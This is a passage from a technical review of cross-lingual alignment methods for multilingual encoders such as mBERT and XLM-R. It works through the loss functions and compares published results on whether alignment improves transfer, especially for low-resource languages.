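This works perfectly only if the two sets of vectors have the same shape. The English words here are at a right angle, so if the Spanish words were at 60 degrees, no rotation could match both pairs. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) gives several reasons why shapes differ: concepts that don't translate exactly, differences in grammar, and differences in the subject and amount of training text.

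### Pulling translations together

L2 alignment changes the encoder itself. It continues training the model to reduce the average squared distance between translations:

loss = mean of ‖sᵢ − tᵢ‖²

In the example, the squared distance between "ate" and "comió" is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.40. It is also 0.40 between "apple" and "manzana", so the loss is 0.40. But the loss would be zero if the encoder gave every word in both languages the same vector, which would make the encoder useless. Researchers prevent this by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Wu and Dredze use the squared distance between the new and old parameters as the penalty.

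Contrastive alignment doesn't require translations to coincide. Wu (2022), in *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?*, explains the difference with "ate" and "comió": linear mapping and L2 alignment bring the two words as close together as possible, while contrastive alignment brings them closer together than either is to other words. For each English word, the loss is

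loss = −log( exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The sum runs over all the Spanish words in the batch, the small group of examples the model processes at once. The constant τ, set to 0.1, magnifies differences in similarity. The full loss adds the same term for each Spanish word, with English words as the competitors, and averages the terms.

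"Apple" has a similarity of 0.8 with "manzana" and 0.6 with "comió". Dividing by 0.1 gives 8 and 6, so the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. For "ate", the similarities are 0.8 and −0.6, and the loss is almost zero. Contrastive training would hardly change these vectors, because each English word is already closer to its own translation than to the other Spanish word. L2 training would keep moving them until each word's vector matched its translation's. Wu and Dredze expected the looser contrastive requirement to do less damage when the word aligner has paired the wrong words.

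### Weak and strong alignment

That loss compares "ate" only with Spanish words, so it produces weak alignment, in which a word is closer to its translation than to any other word in the other language. Strong alignment also requires the word to be closer to its translation than to any other word in its own language.

Suppose the English word "drank" has the vector (0.96, 0.28). Its similarity with "ate" is 0.96, higher than the 0.8 between "ate" and "comió". Weak alignment still holds for "ate" because "comió" is its nearest Spanish word, but strong alignment fails because "drank" is nearer than "comió". If the loss counts English words as competitors too, the fraction for "ate" drops to e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁹·⁶ + e⁰ + e⁻⁶) = 0.17, and the loss rises from almost zero to 1.78. Training would then push "ate" and "drank" apart, or pull "ate" and "comió" together.

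Weak alignment can be perfect even when the two languages lie far apart. For example, all the English words could be in one region and all the Spanish words in another, in the same arrangement. A classifier that learned its boundaries in the English region might then fail in the Spanish one.

Strong alignment is hard to achieve, and transfer may not need it. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that a classifier can rely on the parts of a vector that matter for its task and ignore the parts that mark the language. Two languages could then have quite different vectors overall and still share what a name tagger needs. Making whole vectors similar across languages could even remove useful information about the individual language.

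### Training on translated sentences

Other methods continue the pretraining of a whole model on parallel text. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *InfoXLM*, started from XLM-R and trained it on three objectives at once, with equal weight:

1. The model predicts blanked-out words in ordinary text in 94 languages, as in its original pretraining.
2. The model predicts blanked-out words in a sentence that stands next to its translation. If the input is "She ate the ___" followed by "Comió la manzana", the model can use "manzana" to find the missing word.
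3. A contrastive objective makes the vector of a sentence more similar to the vector of its translation than to those of other sentences, using a store of 131,072 sentences as competitors.

The parallel text was about 42 GB in 14 languages, each paired with English. Chi and colleagues applied the third objective to the eighth of the model's 12 layers, not the last, because the two training goals conflict there. To predict a missing word, the last layer has to retain information about which language the word should be in, while the third objective pushes all languages toward similar representations.

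*On Learning Universal Representations Across Languages* (Wei, Weng and colleagues, 2020) introduces HiCTL, which also starts from XLM-R and uses contrastive training on both sentences and words. The word-level part trains the vector of a sentence pair to be more similar to the words in that pair than to other words in the model's vocabulary. Unrelated sentences are often too easy to tell apart to teach the model much, so Wei and colleagues create harder comparisons by moving the vector of an unrelated sentence part of the way towards the vector of the sentence being compared.

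*ERNIE-M* (2020) combines word-level and sentence-level objectives as well, and draws on monolingual text for the alignment, since parallel text is limited.

### The gains that developers reported

Wei and colleagues reported a gain of 4.2 points over XLM-R on XTREME. The next table shows where the gain comes from. Models in the upper half learn each task from English labels only, while those in the lower half also learn from translations of the English training data into the target languages.

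| Training labels | Model | WikiAnn F1 | TyDiQA F1 | TyDiQA exact match | Tatoeba | Mean of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | XLM-R | 65.4 | 65.1 | 45.0 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| English | HiCTL | 66.2 | 66.0 | 45.7 | 59.7 | 69.6 |
| English and translations | XLM-R | 66.8 | 66.2 | 48.2 | 59.1 | 70.6 |
| English and translations | HiCTL with harder competitors | 69.0 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 69.1 | 74.8 |

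The 4.2-point difference is for the lower half, while the gain in the zero-shot setting is 1.4 points. In the lower half, XTREME's two retrieval tasks, one of which is Tatoeba, gained 9.7 and 10.0 points and account for about half of the average gain over nine tasks.

HiCTL's zero-shot gains over XLM-R are 0.8 points on WikiAnn and 0.9 on TyDiQA. Wu and Dredze found a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs of the same large version of XLM-R on WikiAnn, so a gain of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. For TyDiQA, Wei and colleagues copied XLM-R's score from XTREME, from a run in which its Korean score collapsed. The collapse did not recur when Ruder and colleagues repeated the experiment. If XLM-R had equalled mBERT's Korean score, its average would have been 68.1, above HiCTL's 66.0.

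Chi and colleagues did not test InfoXLM on WikiAnn or TyDiQA. They used XNLI, the question-answering test MLQA, and Tatoeba. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they fine-tuned XLM-R again themselves, and they averaged five runs of each model on XNLI and MLQA. They also trained a version without the contrastive objective, which makes it possible to separate the effects:

| Test | XLM-R | With the two word-prediction objectives | With contrast added (InfoXLM) |
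|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 15 languages | 75.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| MLQA (F1), 7 languages | 65.1 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Tatoeba into English, 14 languages | 57.6 | 65.3 | 77.8 |

Adding the contrastive objective improved Chi and colleagues' results by 12.5 points on Tatoeba, but by 0.5 on XNLI and 0.7 on MLQA, where most of the gain was already present without it.

The size of the XNLI gain also depends on the baseline. Conneau and colleagues had published 76.2 for the same XLM-R model, only 0.3 points below InfoXLM. English accuracy rose by 1.7 points, slightly more than the average, and the transfer gap between English and the other languages hardly changed (10.4 to 10.3 points). The gain may therefore come more from extra training than from better transfer. On MLQA, the gap did narrow, from 17.6 to 15.8 points.

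InfoXLM's large improvement in alignment over XLM-R came with almost no change in transfer accuracy in Urdu and a modest gain in Swahili. InfoXLM found the English translation of an Urdu sentence 73.0 percent of the time, against 36.6 percent for XLM-R, but its accuracy on Urdu XNLI was 67.3 percent, against 67.6. In Swahili, retrieval accuracy rose from 18.7 to 39.5 percent and XNLI accuracy from 65.7 to 67.5 percent.

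### Four tasks, five seeds

Earlier studies of word-level alignment had reported gains with as few as 10,000 translated sentences, usually on one task and in a few languages. Wu and Dredze tested whether such gains would survive a broader test. They aligned mBERT and XLM-R with English using a million sentence pairs for each of eight target languages: Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese. They then fine-tuned the models on English labels for four tasks, with five seeds each. The tasks were XNLI, WikiAnn names, part-of-speech tagging, and parsing, which means working out which word in a sentence depends on which. The table gives the average over the eight languages and English for XLM-R:

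| Model | XNLI | Names | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base, no alignment | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| with linear mapping | 73.4 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 55.6 |
| with L2 alignment | 75.7 | 65.7 | 81.3 | 56.2 |
| with weak contrastive alignment | 76.1 | 66.0 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| with strong contrastive alignment | 76.0 | 66.1 | 81.4 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large, no alignment | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

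None of the methods reliably improved XLM-R. The largest gain in the table is 0.3 points, while the unaligned model's standard deviations between runs are 0.5 to 0.9. Contrastive alignment was at least harmless, but linear mapping lowered the score on names by 12.3 points, with the steepest fall in Chinese, from 45.1 to 21.0. Some of that loss probably comes from an unfair comparison, because Wu and Dredze kept the encoder fixed for linear mapping and trained extra layers on top, but fine-tuned the whole model for the other methods.

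The large version of XLM-R, with about twice as many parameters and no alignment, beat every aligned version of the smaller one on all four tasks. Wu and Dredze conclude that using more raw text and larger models is more worthwhile than alignment.

Results were slightly better for mBERT, a weaker model to begin with. Contrastive alignment added 0.5 to 0.7 points in part-of-speech tagging, and linear mapping added 1.2 on average. The effect of linear mapping varied widely by language. Arabic rose by 13.3 points and Hindi by 9.3, while Russian fell by 4.5, Vietnamese by 2.3 and German by 2.2. Without Arabic, the average would be a loss of about 0.2 points. Linear mapping also raised parsing scores by 1.0 point on average, but Arabic gained 15.3 points while the other eight languages together lost slightly.

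Wu and Dredze repeated the whole experiment with OPUS-100, a more varied, lower-quality collection of parallel text covering 100 languages. The results hardly changed, which they call good news for languages with fewer resources. But they tested no such languages. All eight target languages are in resource classes 4 and 5, and even Hindi, which had the least parallel text of the eight, had half a million sentence pairs. The experiment is good evidence that alignment adds little to XLM-R in well-supplied languages. It can't show whether a language that XLM-R represents badly would gain more, or whether a few thousand pairs would help it at all.

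### Do better-aligned models transfer better?

If alignment training doesn't improve transfer, one possible explanation is that alignment and transfer have little to do with each other. Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, found the opposite. They measured alignment as the share of words whose nearest neighbour is their translation, and transfer as the relative drop from the English score:

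transfer = (target score − English score) / English score

A model that scores 80 in English and 60 in Arabic has a transfer value of −0.25, and values nearer zero are better. The experiments used four models (mBERT, its smaller version distilmBERT, and the two sizes of XLM-R), five target languages (Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese) and five seeds, which gives 100 measurements for each task.

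The rank correlation between strong alignment and transfer ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, depending on the task, the layer, and whether alignment was measured before or after fine-tuning. Strong alignment usually predicted transfer better than weak alignment did. In the last layer, before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.86 for strong alignment and 0.51 to 0.69 for weak alignment.

These correlations are high, but they don't show that improving alignment would improve transfer. The 100 measurements come from only 20 combinations of model and language. Larger models are better aligned and transfer better, perhaps because they are better overall. Spanish is closer to English than Arabic is, which could by itself raise both alignment and transfer. Gaschi and colleagues note that the relationship weakens when only the seed varies.

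They also found that fine-tuning can undo alignment. Training mBERT to tag parts of speech in English reduced its English–Arabic alignment by 90 percent. Training on XNLI increased alignment for all four models, by a factor of 26 for the large XLM-R in Arabic, though from a very low starting point. This could explain why alignment training helps some tasks more than others, and their next experiment supports that. They aligned the models with a strong contrastive loss, either before fine-tuning or during it, and averaged the scores over the five target languages:

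| Model | Parts of speech | Names | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilmBERT | 73.1 | 57.4 | 64.2 |
| aligned before / during fine-tuning | 78.0 / 77.9 | 58.9 / 59.6 | 64.3 / 65.0 |
| mBERT | 74.3 | 62.2 | 69.7 |
| aligned before / during fine-tuning | 78.2 / 78.3 | 62.7 / 64.8 | 68.7 / 70.0 |
| XLM-R base | 78.8 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| aligned before / during fine-tuning | 79.9 / 79.4 | 63.9 / 63.0 | 72.7 / 74.6 |
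| XLM-R large, no alignment | 79.6 | 65.0 | 80.0 |

Alignment clearly helps with part-of-speech tagging, helps less reliably with name recognition, and does not significantly help on XNLI. The smallest model, distilmBERT, gains most. Its Arabic part-of-speech tagging score rose from 51.0 to 66.8, 1.7 points above XLM-R large, which has more than five times as many parameters.

The gains on XLM-R seem to contradict Wu and Dredze, but the source of the word pairs probably explains the difference. Gaschi and colleagues took theirs from bilingual dictionaries. When they used Wu and Dredze's word aligner instead, the smaller XLM-R scored 78.6 on part-of-speech tagging, no better than without alignment, and 61.4 instead of 63.9 on names. Dictionary pairs contain fewer errors, and perhaps also more content words and fewer grammatical ones.

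The gains were again very uneven across languages. The smaller XLM-R gained 4.8 points in Arabic part-of-speech tagging and between −0.1 and 0.4 in the other four languages, so Arabic accounted for more than four fifths of the average gain of 1.1 points. If the test had included another European language instead of Arabic, it would probably have shown almost no benefit from alignment for XLM-R. Gaschi and colleagues suggest that alignment helps most where a language is distant from English and poorly aligned to begin with. If so, alignment could help many low-resource languages, but the study tested only five well-resourced ones.

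### Alignment with Kazakh

Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) ran the most direct test of whether better alignment leads to better transfer, in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They aligned the smaller XLM-R on four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. Kazakh has little parallel text, and they found only 80,000 English–Kazakh sentence pairs, compared with 100,000 for each of the other pairs.

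Their method is a variant of HiCTL with three losses: a sentence-level contrast, a word-level contrast, and the prediction of blanked-out words. They trained a separate model for each language pair with each of the seven possible combinations of one or more losses, 28 models in all. They then trained every model on English examples of two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and sorting sentences by topic with SIB-200, and tested it in nine languages, including Kazakh.

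They tried two kinds of fine-tuning for each task. One updates the whole model, which is the usual practice. The other keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the small final layer that produces the labels. The table shows how many points accuracy changed compared with XLM-R without alignment, as a range over the four language pairs. Each underlying figure is a mean of three seeds.

| Losses in alignment | Parts of speech, whole model | Parts of speech, final layer only | Topics, whole model | Topics, final layer only |
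|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R without alignment (accuracy) | 72 | 63 | 88 | 72 |
| Blanked-out words | −2 to +2 | +6 to +10 | 0 to +1 | −4 to +2 |
| Word contrast | −3 to +1 | −9 to +1 | −4 to −2 | −20 to −6 |
| Word contrast, blanked-out words | −2 to +2 | +6 to +8 | 0 | −6 to +1 |
| Sentence contrast | +1 to +2 | +1 to +4 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +15 |
| Sentence contrast, blanked-out words | 0 to +3 | +1 to +7 | 0 to +1 | +11 to +15 |
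| Sentence and word contrast | 0 to +1 | −2 to +3 | −1 to 0 | +10 to +14 |
| All three | 0 to +4 | −4 to −1 | −1 to +1 | +10 to +13 |

When Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, alignment made almost no difference to topic classification and changed part-of-speech accuracy by at most four points. Most of those changes were no larger than the variation between seeds.

The large gains were in topic classification with only the final layer trained, where every combination with a sentence contrast added at least 10 points. But these gains started from 72 percent, and the best aligned model reached only 87, below the 88 that the unaligned model reached after ordinary fine-tuning. Alignment therefore gave the model something that English training data would have given it anyway. It could still be useful to someone who wants one fixed encoder for many tasks. In part-of-speech tagging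 with only the final layer trained, the biggest gains came from predicting blanked-out words, which is not an alignment objective.

Measures of alignment predicted these results poorly. With the sentence contrast alone, the share of Kazakh sentences whose English translation was among the five nearest sentences rose 6 points, but accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning stayed about the same. The word contrast alone reduced that share by 67 points but lowered topic classification scores by only two to four points. The drop in retrieval shows that this word-level objective failed to align the languages, so its poor results are weak evidence about methods that align individual word pairs, like those of Wu and Dredze or Gaschi and colleagues.

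To look for an explanation, Veitsman and colleagues compared the gradients of the alignment loss and the task loss, which determine how training would change a model's parameters to reduce each loss. A cosine similarity near 1 means that training on one loss also helps reduce the other, while a similarity near −1 means that it increases the other. For part-of-speech tagging, almost all the similarities were between −0.1 and 0.1. For topic classification they were somewhat higher, from 0.12 to 0.18 when the alignment used only the sentence contrast.

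Similarities so close to zero suggest that the objectives are nearly unrelated, though the paper describes this partly as a conflict between them. Moving translations together changes the model in ways that mostly neither help nor harm part-of-speech tagging. The slightly higher values for topic classification fit the accuracy table, where the sentence contrast helped that task when the encoder stayed fixed.

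The paper gives one average per model across all nine test languages, so it doesn't show whether Kazakh gained more than Spanish. Kazakh has much less text than the other eight languages, and a gain of several points in Kazakh alone would raise the average by less than one point.

### Where alignment does help

Alignment improves retrieval by much more than chance could explain. InfoXLM's 20-point gain on Tatoeba covers the 14 languages for which Chi and colleagues had parallel text. Retrieval also improved in 16 of the 22 languages for which they had none, with an average gain of 8.1 points over all 22. Without the contrastive objective, the model did worse than XLM-R in those 22 languages. Searching across languages and collecting translated sentences from the web both depend on this ability. But retrieval measures alignment almost directly, so these gains aren't evidence that alignment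 helps models recognize names or answer questions.

Alignment during fine-tuning can also help, if the training examples come with translations. In *CrossAligner & Co*, Gritta, Hu and Iacobacci (2022) tested this on commands to digital assistants, such as a request to play a song. The model has to recognise the user's intent and find details such as the song's title. They machine-translated the English training commands and added alignment losses while fine-tuning the large XLM-R. With their best combination of losses, averages over 15 test sets in nine languages rose from 91.7 to 96.5 percent for intent accuracy and from 76.5 to 82.1 for F1 on details.

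Most of the gain on intents came from the translations. When Gritta and colleagues trained the model on the translated commands with the English intent labels and no alignment loss, accuracy was already 95.9 percent. Alignment mattered more for the details, where training without it reached only 78.5. The alignment method needs a usable translation system for each target language. Their nine target languages included Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Thai, but none with very little text.

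Nearly all of this evidence concerns encoders. Hämmerl and colleagues found that the vast majority of alignment methods from 2019 to 2023 targeted encoders such as XLM-R and mBERT. Generative models pose an extra difficulty because they have to answer in a particular language. If alignment removed the information that distinguishes Spanish from English, the model might understand a Spanish question but reply in the wrong language. Hämmerl and colleagues therefore argue for balancing shared and language-specific information rather than aligning languages as closely as possible. Veitsman and colleagues also warn that their results for a single encoder may not carry over to generative models.

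## Why might languages with little training data gain least from alignment?

The experiments that found little benefit from alignment mostly tested languages with plenty of text, so they don't settle how well it works for the rest. Alignment might help low-resource languages least, because they lack the data it needs. It might also help them most, because their scores are low and have more room to rise (the headroom hypothesis). Both can be partly right, since a gain depends on two quantities:

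gain in points = room × share of the room that the method closes

The room for improvement is the distance between a language's current score and the best score it could reach. Suppose a high-resource language scores 85 and could reach 95. If alignment closes a fifth of that distance, the language gains 2 points. A low-resource language that scores 45 and could reach 85 would gain 4 points even if alignment closed only a tenth of the distance. The causes below could all reduce the share of the distance that alignment closes in low-resource languages.

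### Scarce and faulty translations

Most alignment methods learn from parallel text or bilingual dictionaries, which are expensive to obtain for low-resource languages (Huang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021, *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*). The text that does exist is often poor. Kreutzer and colleagues manually audited widely used collections and found a lot of low-quality data, particularly in lower-resource languages (cited in *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2024).

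Automatic word aligners probably make more mistakes when they have less text, and each wrong word pair trains the model to bring together the representations of two words with different meanings. An aligner infers that "apple" and "manzana" correspond because they keep appearing in the same sentence pairs. A word that occurs once in 10,000 sentences appears about 100 times in a million sentence pairs, but only about once in 10,000 pairs, where it could match almost any word in the other sentence.

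Gaschi and colleagues got better results with word pairs from a dictionary than with pairs from an aligner, even in well-supplied languages. But *Rethinking what Matters* (Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) found that doing without an aligner didn't help. It tested a method that needs no word pairs, because it averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence and applies the contrastive loss to these averages. Across 65 languages, 29 of them low-resource (resource classes 0 to 2), the version with a word aligner did better in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.5 points. This suggests that faulty word pairs weren't the main obstacle. However, these scores are averages over many languages, so the aligner may still have failed in the ones with the least text.

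The well-documented scarcity of parallel text mainly explains why many languages cannot be aligned at all. It is weaker evidence that alignment works badly for languages that have some. *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation* cites a finding that 10,000 good sentence pairs can greatly improve a language model's translations, though translation may need less data than other tasks.

### Weak vectors and unreadable scripts

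Alignment starts from the vectors a model already produces. If the model has seen almost no text in a language, its vectors may hardly distinguish one word from another, which leaves little to align. Hämmerl and colleagues cite research on older word vectors that found too little training was a major reason two languages' vectors differed in shape. They think this may well apply to models like mBERT.

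Wang, K and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Multilingual BERT to Low-Resource Languages*, ran an experiment that helps to separate weak vectors from a weak link to English. They trained name taggers on top of mBERT and tested them in 27 languages, 11 of which mBERT had not seen in pretraining. For each language they trained one tagger on English labels and another on labels in the language itself. They then extended mBERT for that language and repeated both tests. To extend it, they added 30,000 word pieces taken from text in the language and continued pretraining on that text. The table shows F1 for seven of the unseen languages:

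| Language | Script | mBERT, English labels | mBERT, own labels | Extended, English labels | Extended, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akan | Latin | 22.0 | 75.9 | 49.0 | 79.3 |
| Hausa | Latin | 15.4 | 67.7 | 24.4 | 75.7 |
| Oromo | Latin | 9.3 | 72.0 | 12.3 | 72.8 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 3.3 | 11.8 | 43.7 | 79.1 |
| Tigrinya | Ethiopic | 4.7 | 24.8 | 7.6 | 79.4 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 3.4 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 71.6 |
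| Uyghur | Arabic | 3.6 | 32.6 | 43.0 | 79.9 |

In Akan, Hausa and Oromo, the original mBERT finds names well when trained on labels in the same language, but badly when trained on English labels. Its vectors therefore contain enough information to find names, although capital letters and familiar foreign names probably help. It lacks a connection between these languages and English, which alignment is supposed to provide. This weakens the argument that the vectors contain too little information to align.

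In Amharic, Tigrinya, Sinhala and Uyghur, mBERT fails even when trained on labelled data in the language, probably because of its list of word pieces. When a tokeniser finds no pieces for a word, it replaces the word with a single "unknown" marker, so the model can't tell unknown words apart and alignment can't match them with their translations. Adding word pieces and more pretraining raised the scores of models trained on labelled data in the language to between 72 and 80.

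Other evidence also points to unknown words. Blaschke and colleagues trained and tested topic classifiers within each language. A classifier that counted short sequences of letters scored 66.7 percent on average, while one that used mBERT's vectors scored 58.2 percent. The researchers suspect that mBERT turned many words into the unknown marker in languages outside its pretraining data.

A different script is not in itself an obstacle to transfer between languages. In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) made artificial languages by changing one property of a real language at a time. In one experiment they replaced every word piece with a symbol from an invented script and kept the word order. They pretrained a model on 500 MB of the original text and the same amount of altered text, then fine-tuned it on labels in the original language. It did about as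 well on the altered language as a model fine-tuned on labels in that language. A rare script is therefore a problem when the model lacks word pieces or text for it, and both shortages are common in low-resource languages.

Adding word pieces for a language doesn't by itself connect it to English. After the extension, Tigrinya scored 79.4 with Tigrinya training labels but only 7.6 with English ones, and Oromo also stayed low with English labels. These two languages had by far the smallest text collections of the 11. Sinhala, with about ten times as much text, rose from 3.4 to 34.0 with English labels.

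The source of the pretraining text also matters. Deshpande and colleagues found that transfer in recognizing names was 17 points better when the text in both languages came from similar sources, such as Wikipedia. Low-resource languages often have little besides religious text, while the English text comes from across the web.

### Crowding in a shared model

A model that covers a hundred languages has to represent them all with a fixed number of parameters. Languages with little text have little influence on how training sets those parameters, so alignment may most benefit the languages with more text.

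Languages in one model interfere with each other. When Wang and colleagues extended mBERT for Hindi, its F1 on name recognition with English labels fell from 64.5 to 37.1 in Spanish, from 56.6 to 26.1 in Russian and from 41.7 to 14.8 in Tamil. Its English score barely changed. But these drops came from continuing training on one language and neglecting the rest, so they don't show that the model is too small for all of them.

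More direct tests give little support to the idea that languages lack room in a shared model. Wang and colleagues also trained models from scratch on English and one other language, so only two languages shared the parameters. The extended mBERT scored higher than these bilingual models in seven of the 11 unseen languages, including Uyghur, where it scored 43.0 against 21.9. They attribute its advantage to related languages in mBERT, such as Turkish for Uyghur. Wu and Dredze's single-language models also scored lower than mBERT.

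Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of languages in the alignment data while keeping the total amount of training constant. If the languages were competing for space in the model, scores should have fallen as the number of languages grew. XLM-R's scores levelled off at about 20 languages for most ways of choosing them, and mBERT's kept rising almost linearly. Competition for space is therefore the weakest of the explanations, at least for alignment on up to 65 languages.

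### Losing distinctions that English lacks

Indonesian has two words for "we": "kita" includes the listener and "kami" does not. If alignment pulls both towards the English "we", it also pulls them towards each other, and the model may lose a distinction that Indonesian speakers rely on. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that full alignment across many languages may be impossible without removing such information.

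In *AlignFreeze*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of damage, suspecting that alignment makes a model forget things it learned in pretraining. Earlier research suggests that a model's lower layers hold basic features such as word forms and its upper layers more abstract ones, so they compared ordinary alignment with a version that kept the lower half of the layers fixed. The table gives their results for the smaller XLM-R, counting a language as up or down only if its score changed by more than one standard deviation over five runs.

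| Task | Languages | Average: none / full / lower half fixed | Full alignment: up / down | Lower half fixed: up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 34 | 80.9 / 81.3 / 81.7 | 11 / 1 | 18 / 0 |
| Names (WikiAnn) | 34 | 84.9 / 85.3 / 84.8 | 8 / 8 | 4 / 11 |
| XNLI | 12 | 73.9 / 73.2 / 73.6 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 6 |
| XQuAD | 11 | 61.2 / 59.4 / 59.1 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |

Keeping the lower half of the layers fixed during alignment helped with part-of-speech tagging, where word forms matter most. Full alignment had lowered tagging scores in Farsi (by 2 points) and Hebrew, and partial alignment prevented both losses. It prevented only some of the losses on XNLI and didn't help with named-entity recognition or question answering. So alignment can destroy useful information in the lower layers, but this explains only some of its failures.

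Nothing in this experiment shows that low-resource languages lose more than others. Hebrew is in the middle of the resource scale, and Bakos and colleagues say that their tests over-represented European and high-resource languages and warn that averages over a different set of languages could lead to different conclusions. In their mBERT results on names, for example, the average rose by 0.7 points even though scores fell in 19 of the 34 languages and rose in only four.

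### Distance from English

A classifier trained on English learns English patterns, including word order. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in English, then looked at its accuracy on sequences of three tags, such as adjective, noun, verb. In the other languages, its average accuracy was 50.6 percent on sequences that had occurred in the English training data and 12.1 percent on those that had not. In English, the figures were 90.3 and 63.0 percent.

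Deshpande and colleagues used artificial languages to isolate the effect of word order. Changing the script alone did almost no harm, but changing both script and word order lowered part-of-speech tagging F1 by more than 40 points. Real languages that differ from English in script usually differ in word order too.

Many low-resource languages are also distant from English, so the effects of distance and scarce training data are hard to separate. But distance seems to explain low scores better than small gains. In Gaschi and colleagues' experiments, Arabic gained most from alignment in part-of-speech tagging. Deshpande and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between how well a model aligned the embeddings of two languages and how well it transferred on XNLI. They conclude that researchers should align languages explicitly, because pretraining failed to align even slightly altered copies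 of the same language.

Huang and colleagues tried to make a model tolerate imperfect alignment instead of improving the alignment. One of their methods, which needs no data in the target languages, trains mBERT on extra copies of the English examples with some words replaced by synonyms, so the model learns to give the same answer when the vectors shift a little. Averaged over ten seeds, the method raised XNLI accuracy by 1.6 points, and it generally helped more in languages further from English. Urdu gained 3.2 points, Hindi 3.0 and Thai 2.7, while German gained 1.0, French 0.5 and Spanish 0.4.

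Swahili didn't follow this pattern. It started lowest, at 50.0 percent, and gained only 1.1 points. It also has the smallest Wikipedia of the 15 languages in the test, and mBERT was trained on Wikipedia. Distance may leave room to improve while a lack of text keeps the model from improving, but one language is weak evidence.

### Do low-resource languages gain more or less?

Few experiments report what alignment does in individual low-resource languages, largely because the tests leave them out. Bakos and colleagues could use only languages with parallel text, a bilingual dictionary and a labelled test. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that, in recent benchmarks, the 160 low-resource languages (classes 0 to 2) typically have tests for one to three tasks, all in a single benchmark. The ten best-supplied languages have tests for a median of 14 tasks, across several benchmarks.

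Nguyen and colleagues ran the largest experiment on the question, and their results favour the headroom hypothesis. They aligned the smaller XLM-R and mBERT, fine-tuned them on English labels for part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition and natural language inference, and averaged the results over four seeds. Adding African test sets to the usual ones brought in many low-resource languages. Low-resource languages gained from alignment whether or not they were in a model's pretraining data, and those that were absent gained up to 10 points. Languages in classes 3 to 5 lost slightly.

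This would explain why Wu and Dredze, whose target languages all had plenty of training data, found no reliable benefit from alignment for XLM-R. It also means the usual tests can understate the value of alignment.

The choice of languages to align also matters. In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues aligned each model on only ten languages, drawn at random from a particular group. The scores are averages over the three tasks and all the test languages:

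| Languages in the alignment data | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Ten from classes 4 and 5 | 60.2 | 55.9 |
| Ten from class 2 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Ten absent from pretraining | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| All 65 | 61.9 | 59.0 |

For mBERT, aligning well-supplied languages gained almost nothing, while aligning ten class 2 languages gained 1.7 points. For XLM-R, aligning well-supplied languages gave almost two thirds of the gain from aligning class 2 languages, so it can partly substitute where low-resource languages have no parallel text.

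The 10-point gain is the best result among many ways of choosing the alignment languages, so a typical gain is smaller. Part of the 10 points may also have little to do with alignment. When a model wasn't pretrained on a language, the parallel text is its first training data in that language, and continuing to pretrain on that text might also raise its scores. But alignment also raised scores on AmericasNLI, a sentence inference test in ten indigenous languages of the Americas. Those languages were in neither the pretraining nor the alignment data, so exposure to them can't explain the improvement.

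These results cover encoders. When Nguyen and colleagues aligned Llama 3.1, a generative model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in the target languages rose by 3.1 points on part-of-speech tagging and 1.3 on natural language inference, but F1 on named entity recognition fell by 1.4. They call these results inconclusive.

It is also hard to predict which individual languages will benefit. Bakos and colleagues trained a regression model on their results to predict this, but it overfit to particular languages and failed on new ones. The evidence suggests that low-resource languages often gain the most points when parallel text and suitable word pieces exist, but nobody has tested the many languages that have neither.

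### Labelled examples in the target language

The simplest alternative to alignment is to label some data in the target language, but how much it helps depends on the task. Hu and colleagues compared mBERT trained on English labels with mBERT trained on 1,000 examples in each target language:

| Task | English labels | 1,000 target-language examples | All target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
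| Names (WikiAnn), F1 | 62.2 | 77.9 | 88.3 |
| Parts of speech, F1 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| TyDiQA, F1 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 74.5 |
| TyDiQA, exact match | 43.9 | 46.5 | 62.7 |

Training on 1,000 target-language examples raised scores on name and part-of-speech tagging by about 16 points, far more than alignment did on the same kinds of task. On TyDiQA, it lowered F1 by one point and raised exact match by 2.6. The English training set for TyDiQA is more than three times as large, which put the target-language set at a disadvantage. Question answering also seems to need more examples than tagging does.

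The WikiAnn gain is probably too large, because the model can learn to repeat the mistakes in the automatic labels. The part-of-speech data doesn't have this problem and shows a similar gain.

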